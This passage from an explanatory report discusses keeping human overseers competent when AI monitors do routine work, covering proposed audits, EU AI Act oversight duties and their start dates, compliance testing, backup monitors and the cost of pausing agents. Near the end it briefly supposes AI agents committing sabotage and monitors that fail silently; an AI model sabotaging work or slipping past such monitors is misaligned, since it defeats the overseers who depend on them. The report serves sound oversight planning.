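Regular contributors were also submitting nearly three times as much code, so this apparent collapse in attention may reflect reviewers spreading about as many comments as before over more code. Neither figure measures how well the reviewers understood the code, so the audits should measure that.

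No AI company has tried the audits, so their effect on missed failures is unknown. Auditors who depend on a company for income or access may hesitate to fail it, and engineers may fear blame for work they could not control. Bodkin and colleagues therefore want independent auditors and no penalties for individuals. Even with these safeguards, a team could explain a change well and still have missed a harmful line in it.

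### Legal duties

European banking supervisors warn banks against outsourcing so much that they become an "empty shell", without the substance to run and control their own business. Britain's nuclear regulator requires the "intelligent customer" ability described earlier. Both rightly aim to preserve in-house understanding, but neither duty prescribes a test with planted mistakes. An inspector can check that a bank has a manager for outsourcing or that a nuclear site has a qualified engineer, but can't find out how many of a provider's mistakes those people would catch without such a test.

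Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it safely. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how people should keep that competence once AI does the routine work.

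These duties do not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they start on 2 December 2027 for a list of high-risk uses, including hiring and credit scoring. For AI built into regulated products, such as many medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which set these dates, also exempts systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private hospital that installs a sepsis program in early 2028 might therefore use it for years without these duties. The regulation also weakened a more general duty to train staff. Organisations must now support their staff's understanding of AI, but do not have to guarantee "any specific level" of it. A log monitor at a security firm,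 or an AI company's internal monitor, may well fall outside the high-risk rules.

Regulators will also have to decide what counts as proof of compliance. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast checklists with real tests. A checklist might ask whether someone has told the overseer about automation bias, and a hospital could tick that box after a half-hour course. A real test would measure how many bad outputs overseers catch while watching the system for a set time.

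Langer and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are expensive, need specialists and may not carry over from one workplace to another. It is also unclear how often a client should repeat them, for example after each update. They suggest using a checklist first and testing where its results are unclear. That would save money, but a checklist can give a clear but wrong result about whether anybody is paying attention. Gaube and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe.

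### When another safeguard costs less

Some clients should spend their money on a backup monitor rather than on staff skill. In Gan and Gan's model, staff who have no monitor need a skill of 8.31 to catch 90% of errors. They need only 2.06 if they have a working backup as good as the model's mid-quality monitor. With a slightly better backup, the client can meet the 90% target without any skilled staff.

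The backup has to be independent of the main monitor, and a second tool from the same provider may not be. If the two are independent and run side by side, a sudden disagreement can also reveal a silent failure in one of them, though somebody still has to work out which one is wrong.

Accepting more false alarms also reduces the skill a client needs. To catch 90% of errors, staff need a skill of 4.26 at a false-alarm rate of 20%, about half of what they need at 5%. Catching 99% still takes much more skill, 9.8 at the 20% rate and 15.5 at the 5% rate. For an AI company worried that a single successful act of sabotage could do great harm, stopping the agents may be more realistic than training people to that level.

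Whether stopping the agents is cheaper than keeping expert reviewers depends on how long the monitor is down. If a day without agents costs a company $50,000 and five reviewers cost $750,000 a year, stopping is cheaper when the monitor is down for fewer than 15 days a year, assuming the reviewers would do no other useful work.

A company that saves $750,000 by dismissing its reviewers still has to pay someone to test the monitor on new cases and understand the results, because the monitor can fail silently.
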